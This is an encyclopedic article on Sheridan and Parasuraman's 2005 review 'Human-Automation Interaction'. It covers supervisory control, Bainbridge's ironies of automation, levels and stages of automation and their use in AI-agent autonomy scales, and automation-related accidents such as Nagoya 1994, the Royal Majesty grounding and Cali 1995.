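# Sheridan and Parasuraman's 2005 review "Human-Automation Interaction"

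## The review, its authors and the question it addressed

"Human-Automation Interaction" is a review chapter by the engineer Thomas B. Sheridan and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. It appeared in 2005 in the first volume of *Reviews of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, on pages 89 to 129, though some later works date it 2006. Human factors is the discipline that applies psychology to the design of machines and workplaces. The chapter surveys the branch that deals with people whose work is partly automated, such as pilots flying on autopilot or operators in the control room of a chemical plant.

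The chapter covers taxonomies and qualitative models of how people and machines share work, accidents in which automation played a part, and adaptive automation, where the machine's share of the work changes during operation. It also covers social, political and ethical issues. The practical question behind these topics is what is left for a person to do once a machine has taken over part of a job, and whether a person can do it well. This account is based on the chapter's abstract, works that cite it and its authors' other writings, not on its full text.

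### The authors

Sheridan, born in 1929, completed his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959 with a thesis on the dynamics of human operators, and stayed there for most of his career. He began in mechanical engineering and later also held professorships in applied psychology and aeronautics. Much of his research concerned remotely operated machines, such as robots in space and under the sea. Their operators often cannot steer every movement and have to leave some of the control to a computer at the remote site. In 1978 he and William Verplank, one of his doctoral students, described supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and corrects a machine that does the task. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) tells the history of the field as the people who built it remember it. In his part of that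 history, Parasuraman presents Sheridan's model as the step that led to adaptive automation.

Parasuraman also began as an engineer. For his final-year project at Imperial College London he built equipment to digitise heart and brain signals, and while reading about those signals he found that psychologists used them to measure attention. His 1976 doctorate at Aston University was on vigilance, the ability to sustain attention for a long time. Parasuraman says in *Fellow Profile* that he then applied to more than fifty universities, got ten to fifteen interviews and no offers, and was about to go back to engineering when the University of California, Los Angeles, offered him a part-time research post. Conversations there with Earl Wiener, who was on sabbatical at a NASA research centre in 1980, did much to inspire his early work on automation. He taught at the Catholic University of America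 from 1982 to 2004 and then at George Mason University until his death in 2015. According to George Mason University's *In Memoriam* (2015), he chaired the National Research Council's panel on human factors from 2001 to 2005. Sheridan also chaired it.

By 2005, Sheridan and Parasuraman had published at least two papers together. One, written with the psychologist Christopher Wickens in 2000, classifies automation by the kind of function a machine performs and how much authority it has. The other uses expected-value analysis to assess whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. It weighs the possible outcomes by how likely and how harmful they are. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites both papers.

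### What automation changes

Sheridan and Parasuraman open by claiming that automation changes people's work rather than replacing them. Developers, however, often assume that a machine can take over a person's task while everything else stays the same. Researchers call this assumption the "substitution myth", and *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* applies the term to air traffic control. Under heavy automation, a controller who used to do all the sensing and deciding would mostly watch for deviations and step in when something fails, which is a different job with its own difficulties.

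Sheridan put the point more strongly in *Automation*, an undated statement for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, where he wrote that automation "has not replaced people and never will". This is too strong for single tasks. Sheridan himself later gave the example of the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor, which has to act instantly and without an operator. The claim is more defensible for whole systems. *Ironies of Automation*, by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), quotes colleagues who had pointed out that even a highly automated electric power network needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain and extend it.

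Automation is a machine's performance of a function that a person did or could do, which includes functions that nobody ever carried out by hand. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human-computer interaction, quote a definition that also covers machines that take over only part of a function. An alarm that sorts incoming data for an operator is therefore automation, just as an autopilot is.

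Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better, and researchers have argued ever since about whether such lists are enough to decide the allocation.

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works and what it will do next. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) explain in *Understanding Is Key* that an accurate mental model lets an operator understand the system and predict its behaviour. Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so researchers have to infer it from what people do and say. In an undated statement, Sheridan calls the art of doing so "still very primitive" and adds that some might think it impossible. When investigators blame an accident on a pilot's wrong mental model, they too are inferring what that model was.

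Trust in automation is the hardest of the four to define. The usual definition, given by John Lee and Katrina See in 2004 and repeated in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, is the attitude that a machine will help one achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, found no definition that everyone accepted and offered one closer to behaviour. It defines trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and unpredictability and use the machine anyway, as shown by what people say they intend or by what they do. Behaviour does not always match attitude, since an operator ordered to use a system may use it all day while distrusting it.

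Sheridan also distinguished a person's trust from the machine's trustworthiness. Of the seven attributes he listed, five belong to the machine: its statistical reliability, its usefulness, its robustness when the task varies, how understandable it is, and whether it shows what it will do next. The other two, familiarity and dependence, belong to the user. Which attribute matters most depends on the setting. For the reactor shutdown, reliability is almost all that matters, whereas the buyer of a coffee machine may return it because the instructions make no sense.

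### The supervisor's five roles

In supervisory control in the strict sense, a person gives a computer intermittent commands and receives intermittent reports, while the computer runs its own continuous control loop of sensing, comparing and acting. Following Sheridan, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, divide the supervisor's work into five successive steps. A pilot using an autopilot goes through all five.

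1. Plan. Before take-off the pilot decides on a route and on the altitudes to fly, and thinks about what to do if the weather closes in.
2. Teach. The pilot enters the plan into the aircraft's computers in a form they can execute, such as a heading to hold or a height to climb to.
3. Monitor. The autopilot now measures height and heading and moves the control surfaces to correct any error. The pilot watches the instruments to check that the flight is going as planned and to catch failures.
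4. Intervene. The pilot takes back control once the autopilot has done its part, or interrupts it in an emergency and gives it a new goal.
5. Learn. After the flight the pilot draws on what happened to plan and program the next one better.

Intervening thus covers two different situations. Taking over for a planned manual landing is routine, and the pilot can prepare for it. When the autopilot fails, the pilot must take over without notice and may first have to work out what has gone wrong. This is perhaps why Sheridan's undated statement lists six functions instead of five, with diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. He also doubted that any single model could cover all six, and compared building one to modelling "management".

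A mistake in one role can also show up in another. If the pilot enters the wrong altitude in the teaching step, the autopilot will fly to it, and the pilot then has to catch the error while monitoring. A pilot who compares the aircraft's altitude only with the number on the display will miss the error, because the two match.

The scheme suits machines that a person can program and then watch. Tsamados and colleagues argue that it suits conversational AI systems less well, because people keep giving these systems written instructions during use, which makes it harder to distinguish teaching from intervening.

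### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge had described the weak points of this arrangement two decades before the review. Her paper is short and deals mainly with process industries such as chemical plants, but includes some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that leads to the direct opposite of what one would expect.

Bainbridge began with designers who want to get rid of the operator because they see him as unreliable and inefficient. Designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, so removing the operator does not remove human error. She admitted that published evidence on this was scarce. People who had collected figures were reluctant to release them, partly because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and investigators disagree about where an error began.

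Bainbridge's second irony is that such a designer still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Hornbæk and colleagues call the underlying strategy "maximum automation". The designer did not choose the leftover tasks because people are good at them, and together they may not make a sensible job. A recent retelling, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), leads with another of her lines, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. This follows from the second irony, because if the machine handles everything predictable, the operator gets the unpredictable cases.

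Automation leaves the operator two kinds of task, monitoring the machine and taking over from it, and Bainbridge thought it made people worse at both. Taking over depends partly on manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly, while beginners make it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over, at a time when the plant is already malfunctioning. However, the studies she cited compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. She asserted that experts lose their skill through disuse, which is plausible, but she did not test it.

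Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that although the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, their successors would lack those skills.

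She was blunter about monitoring. Citing vigilance studies dating back to 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Those studies used deliberately monotonous displays, and a control room usually offers more to do, so the half-hour figure is better treated as a warning than a fixed limit. Alarms can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

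Her objection to having a person check a computer's decisions applies however attentive that person is. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to run the process, it is hard to see why it should be relied on to assess the results.

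For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. However, simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Operators also get the least practice in the plants that run best, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

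She also saw that such work is boring but carries great responsibility, and that it gives operators no chance to build the skills this responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. In an undated statement, Sheridan groups such complaints under "alienation", including deskilling, workers' loss of control, misplaced trust and the abandonment of responsibility. The review raised social questions of this kind alongside technical ones, and redesigning a display would resolve few of them.

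### What later work takes from the review

Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) cite the review on monitoring in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a survey of the brain signals that accompany the detection of errors. They cite it twice in the opening pages, first to support the statement that supervisory tasks demand high levels of awareness over long periods. The second time, they cite it alongside a paper by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki to support the statement that vigilance declines under automation. Somon and colleagues count this decline as one part of the "out-of-the-loop" phenomenon, along with a poorer grasp of what the system is doing and too much reliance on it. They mention the review only in passing and do not test its claims.

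A small experiment by Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), reported in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, comes closer to testing the idea. Twelve volunteers spent about 90 minutes supervising a simulated autopilot on a simplified aircraft display and judging whether each change it made followed a rule. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart, and the volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits. This supports the direction of the effect, but the group was small and the waits were very short compared with hours of cruising flight, so the result gives little indication of the effect's size in a real cockpit. Eye-movement recordings showed that time spent on the task and time spent waiting both reduced how much the volunteers looked around, but affected blinks, fixations and eyelid opening differently. Somon and colleagues' "decline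 in vigilance" may therefore cover two problems, since a supervisor can tire of watching or can drift away from the task because it requires no action.

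## Theory: dividing work between people and machines

### Fitts's list

Fitts's list comes from a 1951 report he edited on the future of air navigation and traffic control. Inagaki (2003) gives all eleven entries in *Adaptive Automation*. According to six of them, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. According to the other five, machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculating), and doing many things at once.

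Most of the human strengths on Fitts's list are out of date. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, wrote that machines had progressed considerably in detection, pattern recognition and memory, while inductive reasoning and judgement remained elusive. The entry for inductive reasoning, which means drawing general conclusions from particular cases, is now out of date too. Machine-learning systems acquire their abilities this way, and Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, describe AI systems that generate scientific hypotheses and plan experiments. It is harder to tell whether machines have judgement, because people disagree about what would count as having it.

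Updating the list's entries would still not make it a method. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's objection that a designer needs data on how well people and machines do a task in its particular context, and that such data mostly do not exist. Sheridan still wanted to keep the facts in the list. Drawing on a 1963 argument by Nehemiah Jordan, he proposed treating people and machines as complementary rather than as competitors.

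Inagaki adds that whether the person or the machine does better can change during the job, for instance because the operator gets tired. He gives the example of an airliner, where lateral navigation keeps the aircraft on its route and vertical navigation controls its height. Pilots usually handle both during take-off, may hand vertical navigation over to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A fixed allocation would have to automate neither function, either one alone, or both for the whole flight, and none of these would be practical. Adaptive automation grew out of this objection.

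### Levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank took a different approach to dividing work. While studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, they described a scale of ten ways a person and a computer could share a decision. Sheridan simplified the scale in 1992, and a later version has eight levels.

| Level | 1978 version, from Tsamados and colleagues | 1992 version, from Inagaki | Nearest of the eight levels in Sheridan and Nadler |
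|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to implement | Computer gives no help | 1 |
| 2 | Computer helps to work out the options | Computer offers all the options | 2 |
| 3 | Computer also suggests one option, which the person may ignore | Computer narrows the options to a few | 2 |
| 4 | Computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Computer suggests one option | 3 |
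| 5 | Computer acts if the person approves | Same | 4 |
| 6 | Computer announces its action in time for the person to stop it | Person has a limited time to veto | 5 |
| 7 | Computer acts, then reports | Same | 6 |
| 8 | Computer acts and reports only if asked | Same | 7 |
| 9 | Computer acts and decides what to report | Computer acts and decides whether to report | None |
| 10 | Computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to mention it | Computer decides everything and ignores the person | 8 |

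The versions differ, so a paper that reports a level without naming the version leaves some doubt about what the machine did. Level 1 is fully manual work in the 1992 version, but in the 1978 version it means that a computer carries out what the person has decided. A computer that recommends a single option is at level 3 in the 1978 version and at level 4 in the 1992 version.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in practice. At level 5 nothing happens until the person approves, so a distracted supervisor delays the action, whereas at level 6 a distracted supervisor lets it go ahead. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. The scale therefore combines the person's say in the decision with their knowledge of it.

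Sheridan and Nadler leave the choice of level of automation to the designer and write that no level guarantees safety. They recommend moving back towards manual control when the automation can't handle a situation. This is sensible, but as Bainbridge pointed out, whoever takes over may be out of practice.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns a separate level of automation to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It does so because a single level cannot describe a machine that gathers data by itself but leaves every decision to a person.

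An aid that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts, meaning aircraft about to come too close together, shows how this works. Sheridan and Nadler describe one from a 2001 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman. It predicted the courses of pairs of aircraft up to eight minutes ahead and displayed them. On the 1992 scale, one might rate such an aid as follows:

- Acquiring information: level 7. The system collects aircraft positions without waiting for a request and shows them to the controller.
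- Analysing information: level 7. It works out where each pair of aircraft is heading and displays the result.
- Choosing an action: level 1. It proposes no way out of the conflict, so the controller has to find one.
- Carrying out the action: level 1. The controller tells the pilots what to do.

These ratings are illustrative, and the first two fit the scale only loosely, because its levels describe choosing and acting. They still show that a designer can set the level of each stage separately. If the aid also recommended one new heading, the third stage would rise to level 4 and the fourth would stay at level 1. If it then sent that heading to the cockpit once the controller approved, both stages would be at level 5.

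The stages also help to locate a fault. In one of Metzger and Parasuraman's scenarios, the aid failed to point out a conflict because it had no access to a pilot's intention to change course. The fault was in acquiring information, and a better prediction method would not have helped, because the aid's prediction followed from the data it had.

Inagaki's cockpit examples show that more automation can mean giving the pilot less information. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may be held back until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must decide whether to continue. He puts the collision-avoidance system TCAS at level 4 for choosing an action. TCAS calls out a manoeuvre, such as a climb, but cannot move the controls itself. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds but may disregard it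 if they are sure it is wrong.

Inagaki sees a case for a higher level of automation at the last stage. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, tried to climb away from a mountain with the speed brakes still extended. Pilots almost never need maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so the brakes could have been made to retract automatically, in line with the crew's evident intention to climb.

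Researchers later combined the level and stage of automation, which the 2000 paper had separated, into one measure called *degree of automation*. The degree is higher when the level is higher or when the automated stage comes later in the sequence. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* uses this measure. It makes experiments easier to compare, including those in which higher degrees improved routine work but made failures harder to handle. However, it also returns to a single number, which loses detail that the stages were meant to preserve.

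### Comparing expected values

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their framework as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Its levels and stages describe the choices, but a designer still needs a way to rank them. For detecting failures specifically, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed using decision theory to choose the person or the machine, whichever has the higher expected value. The calculation requires the probability that a failure occurs, the probabilities that the person and the machine will each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

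*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies similar reasoning to a dairy. An alert indicates to the control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The operator can start the cleaning or inspect the container first. When the operator also believes the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels, so the expected cost of inspecting is 0.99997 × 750, or about 749.98 shekels. Cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels, but the probability that it holds milk is only 0.00003, so the expected cost of cleaning without inspecting is well under one shekel.

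With these costs, an inspection would be worthwhile only if the chance of milk remaining were above about 13 per cent. The estimate of the alert's reliability could be wrong a thousandfold without changing the decision. The calculation helps much less when the options are close, or when failures are so rare that nobody has good figures for them. Sheridan found that this kind of data was missing when he considered Fitts's list.

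The best policy at the dairy is to obey the alert even when the operator suspects it is false. Since the operator's opinion never changes the right action, the paper's measure of the operator's responsibility is zero. On the 1992 scale, though, this arrangement is roughly level 4, where the computer suggests and the person decides.

### Sheridan's seven problems

Sheridan did not think that calculation could settle function allocation in general. In 1997 he organised and chaired a debate on whether it can ever be rational, which Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998), in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*, summarised. Richard Pew and Harold Van Cott argued that it cannot, against David Woods and Peter Hancock. In 2000 Sheridan published a list of seven problems, which he and Nadler repeated six years later:

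1. Machines become more capable at the price of complexity that bewilders their designers, which raises the stakes of each allocation.
2. The right allocation differs from stage to stage.
3. Automation looks most promising for tasks of intermediate complexity, but nobody has defined "intermediate".
4. "Human-centred design" is an appealing slogan with inconsistent meanings.
5. Approaches that start from how experts decide in practice, or from the structure of their work, sometimes conflict with theories of how an ideal decision-maker would choose.
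6. Allocating functions is a form of design, and so goes beyond science.
7. People seem bound to let new machines show what they can do, and to accept or resist them as the evidence comes in.

The second problem is an argument for the four stages. The fifth limits the expected-value method, because an experienced operator may recognise a situation and act without comparing probabilities. The sixth is the most far-reaching, because if allocation is design, two competent teams can reach different answers without either making a mistake, and no table of levels will show which answer is better.

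### The dispute over levels

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that putting human control and full automation at opposite ends of one scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes. Surgical robots, for instance, are highly automated yet let surgeons make more precise incisions. He thinks the four stages refine the levels of automation but still present full automation as the goal.

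That last charge is unfair to Sheridan, who left the choice of level to the designer and, as Shneiderman reports, was surprised at how seriously people took the level descriptions. The rest of the disagreement depends on what "control" means. The ten levels describe how much say a person has over each decision, and that does shrink as the computer acts on more decisions. Shneiderman cares mostly about whether people can get the result they want, and automation can help with that. He also accepts that some devices, such as airbags, have to act without anyone's consent because there is no time to get it.

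Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich object to dividing the work so neatly. Their approach, coactive design, starts from what people and machines need from each other during a joint task. The conflict aid needs information about a pilot's intentions that the controller may have heard over the radio, and the controller needs to know that the aid lacks it. Four separate levels would not show either need. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because adding a second axis does not answer it.

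Critics of the levels, however, do not agree on what should replace them. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which he attributes to Johnson and his colleagues. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts collaboration between people and AI as long as people keep the leading role and final authority.

David Kaber, a human factors engineer, pointed out that the levels leave out moral responsibility, as Tsamados and colleagues report. In the dairy, the operator formally decides to start the cleaning but has no good reason to decide otherwise, so it would be odd to blame the operator for lost milk. Zheng and colleagues argue that a person's approval is meaningful only if that person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the machine. Sheridan sat on an expert panel at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre,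 which urged designers to define roles, responsibilities and authority at the outset. This is good advice, but designers have to define responsibility separately because the scale does not include it.

Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the levels and make them finer. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning report that he considered the levels handy and thought researchers should not discard them before they had a substitute. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a handy model is of little use if it predicts poorly in complex work, and that people can reject a theory without having another one ready. Their best practical evidence comes from several airlines that trained pilots with strictly defined levels and later abandoned the levels. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations,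 which do not fit on a single scale from less to more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on oil drilling where a speaker asked whether the levels were useful and nobody answered yes, though the response of one audience is weaker evidence.

Other critics dismissed the whole approach, including the concepts researchers use to judge an allocation of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending mental workload, trust and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) as measurable and well supported by experiments. Their reply supports using these concepts to test an allocation, but it does not show that the level of automation alone predicts how people will perform.

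### Levels and stages for AI systems

Despite these criticisms, such scales have multiplied for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only monitor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, adopts these five levels and recommends stricter controls at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes other scales that rate the agent's performance or role, so a "level 3" agent on one scale may have little in common with a "level 3" agent on another.

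*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for a single scale from 0 to 5 for all scientific research, based on how much people intervene, while *ZGCM-1* (2026) rates each part of AI development separately, much as the 2000 paper did with its stages. In collecting training data, for example, a level 2 system works from a fixed list of sources. A level 3 system looks for gaps and finds new sources, but refers them to a person if they need authorisation or significant spending. Separate ratings are more useful to a developer because they show where a person still has to step in.

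*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a distinction that the original levels lack, between "autonomy", which is how people and the agent divide control and review, and "agency", which is how much the agent is able to do. Reversibility is part of agency, because a person's approval does not make a deleted file recoverable. Two agents that wait for approval, at level 5 of the 1992 scale, can therefore carry very different risks.

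*Mind The Gap* (2026) raises a more basic objection, calling levels of autonomy a fallacy in law and technical standards. On this view, autonomy is simply the absence of a human confirmation step between a model's output and the software that acts on it. This is a fair criticism of the EU AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which does not say where the confirmation step is. It is weaker against Sheridan and Verplank, whose scale puts that boundary between levels 5 and 6.

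Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, address interdependence by modeling the person and the machine as linked control loops, each of which takes in information, compares it with a goal and acts. In emergency care, for example, an algorithm might predict from health data what resources a patient will need, while staff know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more. The loop can represent the patient's needs adequately only if it receives both the prediction and the staff's knowledge. Schrills and Franke present the model as a guide for designers and leave tests of its predictive value to later studies.

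Evidence on how an AI agent's level of autonomy relates to its failures is only beginning to appear. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents by type of failure and compares the forms each type took at low and high autonomy. The low-autonomy cases are needed as a baseline for judging whether a failure had anything to do with the agent working alone. The comparison can show how failures differ in kind but not which level is safer, because the collection contains only incidents that became public and does not record how often agents worked at each level without trouble.

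## Accident reports: hidden modes, wrong mental models and blame

Sheridan and Parasuraman's chapter describes some accidents in which automation played a part. Such accidents test the theory against what people do when an arrangement of work breaks down. Most of the cases below come from a collection that Sheridan and Nadler, who cite the chapter, published for the US Department of Transportation in October 2006. The chapter may have used other cases. The collection's abstract gives a total of 37 accidents, but its text and table contain 38 events: 20 with aircraft, 6 with other vehicles, 5 in process plants and 7 elsewhere. Sheridan and Nadler paraphrased them from longer accounts, often books, so official investigations are a useful check on the details.

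A recurring problem in these cases is confusion about a machine's mode, the state that determines what a given input will do. Inagaki (2005) gives an example in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*. In 1992 the pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and dialled in the number. He had not pressed the button that switches between modes, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain. At a typical approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would have been less than 900 feet per minute.

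Other crews lost track of a mode that had ended or had never begun. In 1972 the whole crew of a Lockheed L-1011 was busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude. The aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades. On Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the navigation system that should have kept the aircraft on its route apparently stayed "armed" because the conditions for engaging it never arose, and the autopilot held the last heading. The only sign of this in the cockpit was probably an amber light that should have been green. The aircraft strayed over Soviet territory and a fighter shot it down.

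### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was about to land at Nagoya, Japan, when the co-pilot accidentally engaged the "go lever", according to FlightGlobal's report on the official findings. This put the autopilot into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The crew still wanted to land, so they pushed the control column forward to lower the nose. According to Sheridan and Nadler, that push would have disconnected the autopilot on other aircraft, and in most modes on this one, but it did not in go-around mode.

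The pilot was now pushing the nose down with the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, while the autopilot raised it by tilting the tailplane itself. Inagaki describes two control loops with opposite goals, each cancelling the other's input as if it were a disturbance. The aircraft became too far out of trim to control, stalled and crashed. Only 7 of the 271 people on board survived, according to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994).

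Sheridan and Nadler attribute the crash to a mismatch between the pilot's mental model and the behaviour the designers had programmed. Inagaki writes more specifically that the pilot knew the autopilot was in go-around mode but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. If so, the mode was not hidden, and the pilot was mistaken about how to leave it. He could feel that the aircraft was not descending smoothly, but that also gave him a reason to push harder. If a clear signal had shown him that the autopilot was tilting the tailplane the other way, he would have had reason to disconnect the autopilot.

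The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission published the official account, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, in 1996. According to FlightGlobal, the commission blamed both Airbus and China Airlines, citing the design of the flight-control computers, pilot error and poor crew training. The report also examines how the airline handled Airbus's modification notices. Airbus had recommended but not required a change to the flight-control computers, and the airline had planned to make it when the computers needed repair.

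The crash finally led the US Federal Aviation Administration to review human factors on automated flight decks. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that most pilots told the reviewers they had learned to handle the automation on the job, and that becoming competent took about a year of regular flying. The reviewers also found considerable evidence that pilots often had a poor understanding of what the automation did.

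### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the failure step by step:

1. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart at the connector. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a known starting point and the ship's speed and heading. The autopilot, which relied on this position, therefore stopped correcting for wind and current.
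2. The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. It stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. It could have triggered a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
3. The receiver marked its data as invalid. Raytheon, which made it, had assumed that any connected device would recognise the mark, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed the autopilot to check for it.
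4. The autopilot had an alarm of its own, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed wherever the ship really was.
5. Wind and sea pushed the ship west for more than 34 hours, until it was 17 miles off its track.

The alarm in step 4 helps explain why experienced officers noticed nothing. GPS reception had been patchy before, and the alarm had usually sounded when the position jumped about. The officers had good reason to expect an alarm whenever GPS data were bad, but this held only for a jumpy signal, not a lost one. They relied on the backup alarm and stopped checking the receiver's own display, a pattern the NTSB called "primary/backup inversion", using Earl Wiener and R. E. Curry's term. The display gave them little help because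 it showed dead-reckoned coordinates in the same size and format as satellite ones. The NTSB compared this with Strasbourg, where the displays for the two descent modes were almost identical.

Officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they used coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plots were not an independent check. Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and regular comparison with it should have exposed the error. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar roughly when and where he expected one, but it was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. On the next watch, lookouts reported red lights to the second officer, who acknowledged the report and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but he told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on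 track. When a lookout later reported blue and white water ahead, he again did nothing.

Sheridan and Nadler's short account differs from the NTSB's in several ways. They write that the cable frayed and that the system changed mode "without warning". The NTSB found no damage to the cable apart from the separation, and found that there was a warning, though a feeble one. More importantly, Sheridan and Nadler give the probable cause as over-reliance on automation and inadequate training. The NTSB also named deficiencies in the bridge system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. It is surprising that Sheridan and Nadler leave out design, because their report lists it first among its remedies.

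### Cali, 1995

The Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, already mentioned for its extended speed brakes, was off course because the pilot had selected the wrong radio beacon. He had asked for clearance to fly the approach that used a beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along its route. The system used "R" for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and required "ROZO" for Rozo, so the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

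Nobody disputes these two events, but Sheridan and Nadler list seven explanations of the link between them, taken from the engineer Nancy Leveson:

- The captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path.
- The approach chart identified Rozo as "R", while the computer required the full name.
- The computer gave no sign that the first beacon it listed under "R" was not the nearest one.
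- American Airlines had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers in South America or trained them adequately in the computer's logic.
- Jeppesen-Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the navigation database, had not told airlines how the two differed.
- No single international standard governed electronic navigation databases.

All seven can be true at once. They compete only over who should have acted differently, since the first two concern the crew and the other five concern people who were not in the cockpit. Recovery was harder because the cockpit displays also left out waypoints the aircraft had already passed. This missing feedback helped keep the crew from realising that the beacon they were looking for was behind them.

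### Four causes and five remedies

Sheridan and Nadler sort the causes of their 38 events into four categories: the design of hardware and software, procedure, management and training. In their table, nine events have only one of these causes, and only the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant has all four. Maintenance workers there had left the pipes from the emergency water tanks blocked. An indicator light showed that a relief valve had received the command to close, but not that it had stuck open. The operators then cut back the emergency water because their training had taught them never to fill the system to the limit.

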